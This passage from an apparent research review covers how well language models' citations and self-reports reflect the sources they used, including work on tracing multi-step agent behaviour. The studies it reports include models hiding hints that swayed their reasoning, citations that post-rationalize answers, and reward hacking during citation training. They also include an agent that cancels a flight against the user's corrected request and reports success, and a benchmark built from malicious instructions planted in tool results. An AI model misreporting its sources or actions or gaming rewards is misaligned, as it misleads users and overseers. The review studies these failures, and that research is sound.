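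A fair test needs models with public training records. Yu, Xing and colleagues ran such a test in an October 2026 paper that shares its main title, *The Attribution Blind Spot*, with another paper. They used *CheckMIABench* (2026), which provides cleaner splits and checks them with classifiers that never see the model. The exact order of the training data is known for five Pythia models, so the researchers could compare texts that a model had already seen with texts that came later in training.

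The AUC was between 0.505 and 0.510, no better than chance. For OLMo-2, a larger model with open training data, it was 0.508, but that test was too small to reliably detect an AUC below about 0.57. The second paper also states that date-based labels don't show what a model actually saw in training.

These results make dates and style the most likely explanation for most of the original signal. Pythia's models are smaller than the nine in the first study, so larger models may show some sign of familiarity, though probably a weak one. Duan and colleagues found that other methods also did little better than guessing on Pythia models in most kinds of text. One reason is that the models train on a huge amount of text and see most of it only about once. Another is that "unseen" text is rarely all new. In the unseen Wikipedia articles that MIMIR draws on, about a third of the seven-word sequences,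 on average, also appeared in the training data.

### Predicting the winner of a conflict

The second paper had more success with a different task, predicting whether a model would follow a passage or its memory when the two conflicted. Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B passages that contradicted answers it had given from memory. They measured how much its hidden states differed overall from those produced by a passage that agreed with its memory. The size of this difference predicted which source the model would follow with an AUC of 0.96 on 112 questions, compared with 0.87 for ContextCite.

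Information in the hidden states also affects which source the model follows. In OLMo-2, pushing the hidden states along a direction learned from other examples reversed 215 of the 500 answers that had initially followed memory.

Testing a model with a passage that conflicts with its memory doesn't show which source it used when the two agreed. Yu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" both with and without a passage naming Paris. If a new passage names Rome and the model answers "Rome", it has followed the changed evidence, but it might still have produced the original "Paris" from memory.

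### When either source would have been enough

Better detectors might not solve this last problem, because an answer may not have a single source. Philosophers call it causal overdetermination when an effect has two causes and either would have been enough alone, as when two fires meet and burn down a house. The house would have burned without the first fire, and also without the second, so by a simple counterfactual test, neither caused the damage. Many philosophers conclude that the test is inadequate and that both fires are causes.

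In a related case, called preemption, the first fire destroys the house before the second one arrives. The first fire is clearly the cause, even though the house would have burned without it. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the sequence of events, which the counterfactual test leaves out.

A model's answer could come from the passage alone or from the passage and memory together. If reading the date from a passage shut down recall from memory, the passage would be the source, and a method that examined the model's internals might be able to confirm it. Brink and colleagues cite evidence against this picture. In that research, the two kinds of knowledge traveled through largely separate attention circuits, and neither directly suppressed the other, which is closer to the case where both sources produce the answer together.

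Removing memory as well as passages would give a fuller account, but nobody can delete one fact from a model as cleanly as one can delete a passage. The nearest equivalent is a pair of models like those of Trinh and colleagues, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Suppose the two models in the opening example were such a pair:

| | No passages | Both passages |
|---|---|---|
| Without the memory | −3.00 | −0.20 |
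| With the memory | −0.30 | −0.20 |

Relative to the bottom-right value, removing the passages lowers the log-probability by 0.10, and removing the memory doesn't lower it. Removing both lowers it by 2.80. The Shapley values are 1.45 for the passages and 1.35 for the memory. This division is fair in that it treats both sources by the same rule, but it doesn't mean that the model took 52% of "1791" from the passages.

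Operators can often ask a more definite question than whether the model read or remembered its answer. In the passport example, they need to know whether the answer will change when the fee on the page changes. They can test this directly by replacing $130 with another amount and rerunning the model, even if the original "$130" came from both the page and the model's memory.

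## Do a model's own citations report what it used?

Few readers have the time and skill to rerun a model with altered passages, but citations come with the answer. Many systems tell the model to cite its passages as it writes, which requires no extra runs or access to the weights. What these citations could show about which passages the model relied on depends first on when the system chooses them.

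### When the system chooses a citation

Some systems add citations after the model has written its answer. In the simplest version, which Wallat and colleagues call generate-then-retrieve, the model answers without any documents, and a search component then looks for pages that support the answer. The answer can't have relied on those pages, because they weren't in the context. In another version, the model reads retrieved documents before answering, but a second, independent search supplies the citations. The cited page may be one that the model read, but nothing ensures it.

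When a model cites as it writes, the cited passages were at least in its context, but it usually adds each citation after writing the statement. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model generates a statement, then generates its citation from a context that includes that statement. A model that has already written "The opera premiered in 1791" can therefore cite whichever passage best matches the sentence, even if it didn't use that passage to produce the date.

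A system can also select the evidence before it writes. If the model receives only the selected passages when it writes a sentence, no other passage can have directly influenced that sentence, though the model could still have written it from memory. If the model can read everything while it writes, the other passages can influence the sentence too. Command R+, which Cohere trained for RAG, first predicts which documents it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes one with them, but all the documents stay in its context throughout.

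| When the system chooses the citation | What it could guarantee | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer, by a separate search | Support, if the system checks it | Whether the model ever read the page |
| During the answer, by the model | The passage was in the context | Whether the sentence relied on it |
| Before the answer, with only the selected passages in the context | No other passage influenced the sentence directly | Whether the sentence came from memory |

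### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations that Command R+ writes with its answers. They reasoned that if a citation shows where a statement came from, adding irrelevant text elsewhere shouldn't change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

They gave the model questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, along with five retrieved documents for each. From each answer they took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document for that phrase in 12% of cases when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

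Wallat and colleagues describe this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The model might have taken "Emperor penguin" from the right document both times and cited a second document only because the phrase now appeared there too. The researchers acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

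In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompt supplied five passages and required exactly one citation per sentence. From each sentence of the answer, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters, appended them to another passage and reran the model. They then found the new sentence that best matched the old one and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

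In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited passage 1, an article about him. Passage 4 was the plot of a Batman cartoon episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the context.

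### The missing control

A raw rate counts every citation of the altered passage, including any that the model would have given without the planted words. Wallat and colleagues reported raw rates. Khan and Bhuyan added a control run, which uses the same context without the planted words, and subtracted its result:

attributable rate = share of cases citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

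The control rate is zero by design for a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage for that sentence.

The researchers had to run the control for passages swapped in from another question. The four models they tested cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so the raw rate was nearly right.

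The control made the biggest difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers picked these passages because the original answer cited them, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, the new answer cited 79–90% of them somewhere, a drop of 10 to 21 percentage points. The high raw rate therefore reflects only how the researchers chose the passages, and isn't evidence of post-rationalization. When they counted only citations on the matching sentence, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

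The table gives the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the other two cases.

| Dataset | Relevant passage it hadn't cited | Passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the first column as roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but adding QAMPARI brings the total to 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower. Its passages come from the wider web and its answers are longer, and the researchers can't tell which difference explains the lower rate. A rate from one dataset shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

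### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both studies used Natural Questions and planted words in relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, but one found 57% with Command R+ and the other found 14% with Qwen. The tests differ in more than the model, so these results don't show that Qwen cites more faithfully than Command R+.

The citation format is probably the most important difference. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it can add a citation to the altered document and keep the correct one. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so Qwen could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original citation.

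The studies also calculated their rates from different sets of cases. Wallat and colleagues counted only the reruns in which the original phrase reappeared, about two-thirds of the total. For random documents, the model cited the altered document in 116 of 936 such cases, or about 12%. Out of all 1,344 cases, the rate would be about 9%. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, because the chosen words reappear in 60–74% of answers even when nobody has planted them.

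The planted text also differed. Wallat and colleagues used a phrase that Command R+ had marked with a citation, while Khan and Bhuyan used whichever four words were longest, even if they broke off mid-sentence.

### Could it be obedience?

Both studies interpret a moved citation as post-rationalization, but the model may just be following instructions when it cites the altered passage. The prompt tells Qwen to answer using only the numbered passages, and after the planting, the altered passage does contain words from Qwen's answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it applies.

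It is more plausible for some planted text than for other text. Adding the four words "opera premiered in 1791" to a passage about the costumes of *The Magic Flute* would arguably make the passage support the date. "Heath Ledger plays the" leaves out the role, so it supports the answer only if the reader fills in the rest. Checking whether each altered passage supports the sentence would help separate these cases. If it does, the new citation is at least correct, and if it doesn't, the model probably matched words without regard to the passage's meaning.

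On either interpretation, the test shows little about where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 in both runs, or from memory in both. A citation that stays in place isn't necessarily faithful either, because a model that answers from memory could cite the same matching passage each time. The experiments do show that a few matching words can be enough for a model to cite a passage.

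### How one model decides to cite

Evidence from inside a model also suggests that matching plays a large part. In June 2026, van Dort and Heuss studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to add a citation. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another:

1. Run the model on a question with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and save the output of each component.
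2. Run it on the same question with an irrelevant document of the same form.
3. Copy the output of one component from one run into the other, and let the model carry on from there.
4. Measure the change in the model's preference for citing, which is its score for an opening bracket minus its score for a full stop.

The effect of a component is:

(patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's output from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises the preference to 1, the effect is 3/6, or half the difference. Copying in this direction finds components that can help cause a citation, while copying in the opposite direction finds components that are necessary for one.

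The process seems to start with the name that the document and the question share. In the first layer, a feed-forward component adds information to the model's representation of "Uganda" in the document, and that information then passes to "Uganda" in the question. Replacing the hidden state at "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording was the same in both runs. That hidden state apparently records that the name also occurs in the document.

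Many attention heads in the middle layers then contribute to the citation behavior. Disrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the behavior, but restoring one component typically recovered only 10–30%. This suggests that the model cites only when several conditions are met, so the behavior is easier to break than to induce.

The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", wasn't among the factors that most affected the decision to cite, although signals from earlier layers do come together at the answer's position. One might expect that representation to have a large effect if the citation reported the source of the answer. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the decision to cite may come from a shortcut that runs in parallel with writing the answer.

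The experiment may exaggerate how much names matter. The irrelevant documents were about different subjects, so a matching name was one of the clearest differences between the two runs. A document about Uganda's lakes would be a stricter test because it would mention Uganda but not its capital.

The researchers also strengthened or weakened the components they had found. Multiplying by 1.2 the outputs of the components that promote citation restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of the necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. But across the whole dataset, strengthening the components increased correct citations and also slightly increased unwarranted ones. The components seem to control how readily the model cites rather than make it cite what it used.

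On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, each with several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers citing exactly the required documents only slightly, from 0.1% to 2.4%. Citations in an unexpected format, such as "from Document 1", may have made both figures too low.

These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the patching used questions and documents with a single sentence structure. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't confirm that answering and citing use separate pathways.

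### Asking the model what changed its answer

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, provide another kind of self-report. Researchers test it by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as the answer a professor supposedly favors, and checking whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), experiments in 2023 showed that such hints could sway models without appearing in their reasoning, and a 2025 study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own tests of 12 open-weight models found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases where models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer, and in 11.8% they appeared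 in neither. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to do the task, which it may not when a hint supplies the answer. Hint tests also plant one known cue and measure one predefined behavior, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out, so their rates may not apply to influences that nobody planted.

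A more direct approach is to ask the model what it relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) told models to end each answer with a line starting "RELIED ON:" that listed any supplied information the answer depended on, or said "none". They checked this line with a removal test. A user's suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, but gave it in at most one of four reruns without it.

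They tested eleven leading commercial models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it was influential. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini named influential suggestions 71% of the time, but it also named 65% of those that weren't influential, so its reports were hardly more informative.

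The eleven models' balanced accuracy, which here weighs omissions and false credits equally, was between 0.50 and 0.66. Guessing would score 0.50.

With retrieved passages, a model may have the opposite problem and credit a passage that didn't determine its answer, which resembles post-rationalization. Zhou, Sang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, science questions with misleading passages from FaithEval. The model named the passage in 98% of cases where the passage was influential, but also in 65% of cases where it wasn't.

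As with ablation scores, a model that can give the premiere date of *The Magic Flute* without any passages should report "none" under this test, even if a passage states the date. A reader who wants to verify the date still needs that passage, so a system could cite the passages that support the answer and list separately the ones the model relied on.

### Does training for correct answers help?

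Many search assistants learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The reward often depends only on whether the final answer matches an answer key. Khan and Bhuyan used their planting test to check whether this training also makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it.

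It made no detectable improvement. Search-R1's attributable rate differed from the original model's by between −1.2 and +4.3 percentage points across the four datasets, and ReSearch's by between −1.6 and +0.8. R-Search was slightly worse on all four, but only its increase of 3.0 points on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The result isn't surprising, since training didn't penalize these agents for wrong citations.

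The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. The agents had also been trained to run several searches in their own format, but the study had them answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. If it skipped the questions whose answers were hardest to cite, its rate would look better than it should.

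### Rewarding citations by removal

Chuang and colleagues developed SelfCite, which rewards the citation itself. For each statement, SelfCite calculates the statement's log-probability with only the cited sentences in the context, then with everything except those sentences:

reward = log *p*(statement | cited sentences only) − log *p*(statement | context without the cited sentences)

The reward is high if the cited sentences are sufficient and necessary for the model to produce the statement. Suppose one sentence in the context gives the premiere date of *The Magic Flute*, and the model doesn't know the date from training. The log-probability of "It premiered in 1791" might be −0.20 with the full context and −3.00 without any context.

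| Citation | Log-probability with only the cited text | Log-probability without the cited text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence with the date | −0.30 | −3.00 | 2.70 |
| A sentence about the costumes | −3.00 | −0.20 | −2.80 |
| Every sentence in the context | −0.20 | −3.00 | 2.80 |

SelfCite computes its reward from the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label citations. But it has the same weaknesses as ablation, so citing one of two duplicate sentences would receive almost no reward, and neither would citing a source for a date the model could give without it.

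Chuang and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already learned to cite. In one experiment, they had it generate ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. In another, they trained it on about 2,000 questions to prefer the high-reward citations over its original ones, so that it no longer had to generate ten. They measured citation F1, which combines recall and precision, on questions about long documents:

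| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training | 77.9 |
| Training, then choosing the best of ten | 79.1 |

The accuracy of the answers hardly changed. GPT-4o scored the citations by whether the cited text supported the statement, so the results show that rewarding a model for citing text it relies on can improve how well its citations support its statements. They don't show how often the model used the text it cited, although the reward probably improved that too.

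### Rewarding faithful reasoning

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent with rewards for its reasoning. Their method, VERITAS, builds on Search-R1, which alternates between thinking, searching and reading the results. The main new reward depends on whether the agent's next thoughts properly use what it just retrieved. A second depends on whether the final answer appears in the thinking before it, and neither reward involves citations.

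Using a large model to judge every step would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller one on 24,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments. The smaller model's judgments matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples. The new rewards had weights of 0.05 and 0.02, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

Training with only the reward for retrieved information raised the share of steps judged faithful to that information from 0.608 to 0.697, averaged over seven question sets, and the share of exactly correct answers from 0.431 to 0.447. This is encouraging because the agent's reasoning became more faithful without making its answers less accurate. But the same judge supplied the reward and scored faithfulness, so some of that improvement may come from the agent learning what the judge accepts.

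Both rewards measure whether one piece of text follows from another. An agent could satisfy them by summarizing a retrieved page accurately and then giving an answer it already knew, as long as the answer also appeared in its thoughts.

### Teaching a model to report influence

Zhou, Sang and colleagues used the results of their removal test to train models. Their method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses, changes only the last line, and trains the model on the corrected responses. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise, the line is "RELIED ON: none".

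For user suggestions, this raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. In the harder case, where the answer agreed with the suggestion, accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.77. Training also raised balanced accuracy on FaithEval's passages, which CREDIT hadn't used, from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

The effect of training depends on where the model learns to disclose an influence and which kinds of influence the examples cover. Another version of Qwen3-8B learned to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, where its balanced accuracy was 0.74, but its final line still scored 0.50. When a model trained only on user suggestions, its balanced accuracy in reporting the influence of tool outputs, such as search results, fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

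An accurate report doesn't prove that a model can observe its own workings. The model may have learned which questions tend to be difficult for it, and therefore when it probably needed help. In cases where the model had adopted a suggested answer, a classifier given only the question and the suggestion predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the model with an AUC of 0.78. Adding the model's own report raised this to 0.87. Zhou, Sang and colleagues don't claim that the model introspects, and they recommend rerunning it without the information when the stakes are high.

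### When the score becomes the reward

A score that works well as a monitor may become less reliable once a model is trained to raise it, because training favors anything that increases the score, including behavior the score's designers didn't want. SelfCite gives the clearest evidence of this for citations.

In the *Magic Flute* example, citing every sentence earns the highest reward, even though it is useless. To reduce this risk, Chuang and colleagues excluded most candidates with more than 384 tokens of cited text and added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training data, so that length alone wouldn't distinguish good citations from bad ones. Without the added sentences, training increased the average citation from 84 tokens to 153 and lowered F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 60.5. With them, F1 reached 71.5.

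Even with this precaution, more training eventually made the citations worse. F1 peaked at 71.5 with 2,000 examples and fell to 64.4 with 8,000, while the average citation grew to 195 tokens. The researchers suggest the model was overfitting to biases in its training data. They noticed the problem because GPT-4o's scores and the citation lengths were separate from the reward.

*RSAT* (2026) trains small models to answer questions about tables and cite individual cells. The reward includes an entailment model's score for how well the citations support what the model writes. A model could take the same shortcut here and raise that score by citing the whole table, so the reward also includes a term that favors short citations.

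The evidence from VERITAS is less clear. When Xu, Wu and colleagues applied the faithfulness reward from the start of training, the faithfulness score reached 0.766, but accuracy was only 0.433. When they introduced the reward gradually after the first round, faithfulness was 0.697 and accuracy was 0.447. They call the first result reward hacking, but its accuracy was about the same as the original agent's 0.431, so the reasoning may really have become more faithful without improving the answers. A separate judge, or people reading a sample of the reasoning, could help determine whether it did.

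They also found a more obvious failure in an existing version of Search-R1, whose training included a reward for using the correct format. The agent often ran one search after another without discussing the results, until it had no searches left and had to answer. The share of its answers that appeared in the preceding thoughts was 0.150, compared with 0.808 for the standard version. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this, because its accuracy of 0.436 was about the same as the standard version's.

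Khan and Bhuyan propose turning their planting test into a training penalty, so that a model loses reward whenever its citation follows the planted words. Nobody has reported trying this. A model might learn to cite the right passage, but it might also learn to ignore the last few words of every passage, because the test always plants them there. It would then pass the test but still be just as likely to cite a passage for matching words elsewhere in it. Varying the position of the planted words would make this harder. Developers would still need a different test to measure the result, such as changing a fact in the cited passage and checking whether the answer changes.

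## What changes with long documents and multi-step agents?

In most of the examples so far, the model received passages and answered directly. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools such as web search, may take dozens of steps before it answers. Its answer can then depend on a page only through something the agent wrote about it.

Suppose a user asks what a museum visit will cost for two adults and two children. The agent takes three steps:

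1. It reads the museum's page, which lists tickets at $18 for adults and $7 for children.
2. It writes a note: "Family total: $50".
3. It answers, "Your visit will cost $50."

Leave-one-out might then give these results for the answer:

| Removed | Log-probability of the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.10 | |
| The page | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| The note | −1.60 | 1.50 |

Removing the page changes little because the note already contains the total. Removing the note matters more because the model would have to redo the sum. But a reader who wants to verify the $50 needs the page. If the page had listed adult tickets at $20, the agent would have written $54 in both its note and its answer. A removal test on the finished transcript doesn't detect this dependence on the page because it leaves the note unchanged.

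If the note had only copied a price from the page, the two would be duplicates and both might score close to zero. Some agents also delete old pages from their context to save space, which leaves only the note to test.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, applies the distinction between influence and support to agents. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. None of the benchmarks cataloged in the survey tests the complete chain from the original evidence to the final output.

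### Tracing an answer back through notes

One solution is to apply attribution repeatedly. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, treat a conversation as a series of turns, each of which is a message from the user, a message from the agent, or a tool's result. Their method works backward from a statement in the answer:

1. Score every earlier turn with an existing attribution method and keep up to three with the highest scores.
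2. If a turn came from the user or the system's instructions, stop there.
3. If the agent wrote it, score the turns before it in the same way.
4. If it is a tool's result, go to the agent's call that requested it and continue from there.

A correct trace of the museum answer would lead back to the note, then the page, then the agent's request for the page, and finally the user's question.

The researchers tested this on about 3,600 statements from ConFETTI and TauBench, two sets of conversations in which agents handle tasks such as flight bookings and store returns. The table compares scoring once with scoring repeatedly. Source recall is the share of true starting points that a method finds. The first two rows show results for Qwen2.5-7B, while the similarity scores are averages over four models.

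| Scoring method | ConFETTI, once | ConFETTI, repeated | TauBench, once | TauBench, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.0% | 84.5% | 22.9% | 76.0% |
| Average attention | 34.6% | 94.1% | 16.0% | 88.5% |
| Embedding similarity | 58.5% | 80.7% | 39.8% | 76.5% |

The paper's text gives slightly different ContextCite figures for ConFETTI, 41.6% and 85.7%, but the improvement is about the same.

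Source recall is less informative than it looks because it only credits finding the starting point, which is usually a user's message. In the museum example, that would be the question about prices, so finding the page wouldn't count. F1 across every turn in the chain, a broader measure, rose from 0.44 to 0.77 for ContextCite on ConFETTI.

Embedding similarity reached almost the same source recall as ContextCite, even though it only compares the meaning of texts. High source recall is therefore weak evidence that a method has found what the model relied on. At identifying which turn led to which on ConFETTI, similarity had an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.67 for ContextCite and 0.73 for attention.

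Language models also produced the correct answers for this test. GPT-5.4 chose the statements, and four GPT models independently traced the chain of turns behind each one. For most statements, the researchers used a chain with exactly the same turns as at least one other model's. Three of the researchers also reviewed GPT-5.4's chains for 100 statements and accepted 95%, and one settled 52 difficult cases by hand.

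These chains show which earlier turns a careful reader would consider necessary. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with them doesn't reveal what inside the model caused its output. GPT-4.1 also wrote the agent's side of the TauBench conversations, so Qwen's scores measure how Qwen processes another model's text. When Qwen and Llama regenerated the agent's messages themselves, repeated scoring still did much better than scoring once.

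### How errors build up

Longer chains give an attribution method more chances to make a mistake. If a method picked the right turn 90% of the time at each step, and its errors were independent, it would trace a three-step chain correctly 73% of the time and a seven-step chain 48% of the time. The average chain in TauBench has about seven steps. Tokengeist's odds are better than in this example because the link from a tool's result to the call that requested it is certain and the method can follow several branches. But the extra branches can also add turns that had nothing to do with the answer.

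Tracing can also go wrong when an agent's note combines several sources. Tokengeist starts from one chosen statement, but at later steps it scores each of the agent's messages as a whole. If the agent's note also covered opening hours, parking and train times, the trace from "$50" could lead to the train timetable. Tracing individual sentences would be more precise, but Tokengeist leaves that to future work.

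Even an imperfect trace can help someone find where a mistake began. In one ConFETTI conversation, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrected the request to just the hotel. The agent canceled the flight anyway and reported success. The annotated chain leads back to the first request. For false statements like this one, repeated scoring with attention found the source of the error with an average F1 of 0.66, versus 0.16 for scoring once.

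*TRACER* (2026) trains an agent to list the tool results behind each sentence of its answer as it writes, and rewards the agent when the list passes verification. This avoids reconstructing the chain afterward, but the list is still a self-report, like the citations in the previous section.

### Finding what caused an agent's action

An agent can also act on what it reads, for example by sending money or deleting a file. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 1,351 records of agents at work. Many of the records come from tests that plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Each record ends in an action that served the user's task, an unsafe action, or a refusal.

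The annotations name one primary cause for each outcome, such as a user's request or an instruction hidden in a tool's result. Some records of unsafe actions also include an "attack chain", which traces how the harmful influence spread, and an "execution chain", which lists the steps that carried out the action. An attribution method has to rank all the steps before the outcome, ideally with the primary cause first.

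The researchers tested two simple methods. Leave-one-out put the primary cause first in 53.7% of cases. Incremental scoring, which adds the steps one by one and records how much each raises the probability of the outcome, did so in 36.9%. Both did worse when other steps came between the cause and the outcome:

| Outcome | Leave-one-out, cause just before | Leave-one-out, cause further back | Incremental, cause just before | Incremental, cause further back |
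|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served the user's task | 100% | 12.0% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Unsafe action | 85.2% | 36.8% | 41.3% | 30.1% |
| Refusal | 94.6% | 44.6% | 18.0% | 12.7% |

The perfect scores are for very short records with only two steps to choose from. The 12.0% is what we would expect from the museum example, because once an agent has started a task, its own earlier steps make the next one likely, even without the user's request. Incremental scoring does better here because it measures the request's effect before those steps appear.

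The pattern is similar for chains. Leave-one-out's top three included 64–90% of the steps in execution chains (how the agent carried out an unsafe action), depending on the source of the records, but only 21–29% of the steps in attack chains (how the harmful influence spread).

Some errors may be disagreements about what counts as the cause. A language model helped annotate the records, and the researchers acknowledge that some records have other plausible explanations. Requiring a single primary cause also simplifies scoring but misrepresents cases where two steps mattered equally.

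### Checking the citations in research reports

Research agents search the web many times and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used a program to extract each cited sentence from such reports and fetch the page it cites. They then separately checked whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supports the sentence's facts. A language model judged topic and factual support.

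| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
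| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A monitor that only tested links would have given GPT-5.4 a perfect score, although more than half of its citations failed the factual check. The last three columns don't show how often a model produced a report with citations. Pixtral Large did so for only 17% of queries, so its figures are based on few reports.

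The support rates are far below the 89% that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found for Google's AI Overviews, partly because this test is stricter. It compares each sentence with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation was only for the last sentence. To calibrate the judge, the researchers reviewed 50–100 of its verdicts, but they report no error rate.

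In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations with supported facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. They attribute the drop to information overload, which is plausible. But longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support with a single page, or the agents may have written from their own notes and lost details. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

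### Citing passages in long documents

Long documents make citation harder even without an agent. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 on contexts of up to 48,000 tokens and checked their citations with an entailment model. On questions that need several documents, citation F1 was 58.6 out of 100 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56.1 for GPT-4o, 41.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.4 for Qwen2.5-3B.

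In one experiment, lengthening the context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens with irrelevant text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's HotpotQA score by about 10 points but barely changed GPT-4o's. Giving a model only the most relevant parts of the context often helped. On Natural Questions, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's citation F1 from 25.1 to 51.6.

The paper concludes that open models tend to rely on memory instead of the context. Its citation scores can't establish this, because a model could take a fact from one passage in the context and cite another.

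A newer study, *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the size of the cited passages matters too. It tested four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on datasets whose average document length ranged from 4,600 to 17,500 words. The study divided the same documents into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and compared statements that cited similar amounts of text in total.

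Citations were usually best with chunks of four to eight sentences. For statements by Llama-3.3-70B that cited 8 to 15 sentences, citation F1 was 0.37 with single-sentence chunks and 0.67 with eight-sentence chunks. One reason longer chunks help is that a sentence often depends on its neighbors, for example when it refers to someone only as "he". Chunk size hardly affected the correctness of the answers.

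Part of the gain comes from how the study measures precision. A chunk counts as relevant if any of its text is relevant, so grouping a useless sentence with a useful one improves the score. Larger chunks also give the reader more text to search for the evidence.

### Images, audio and video

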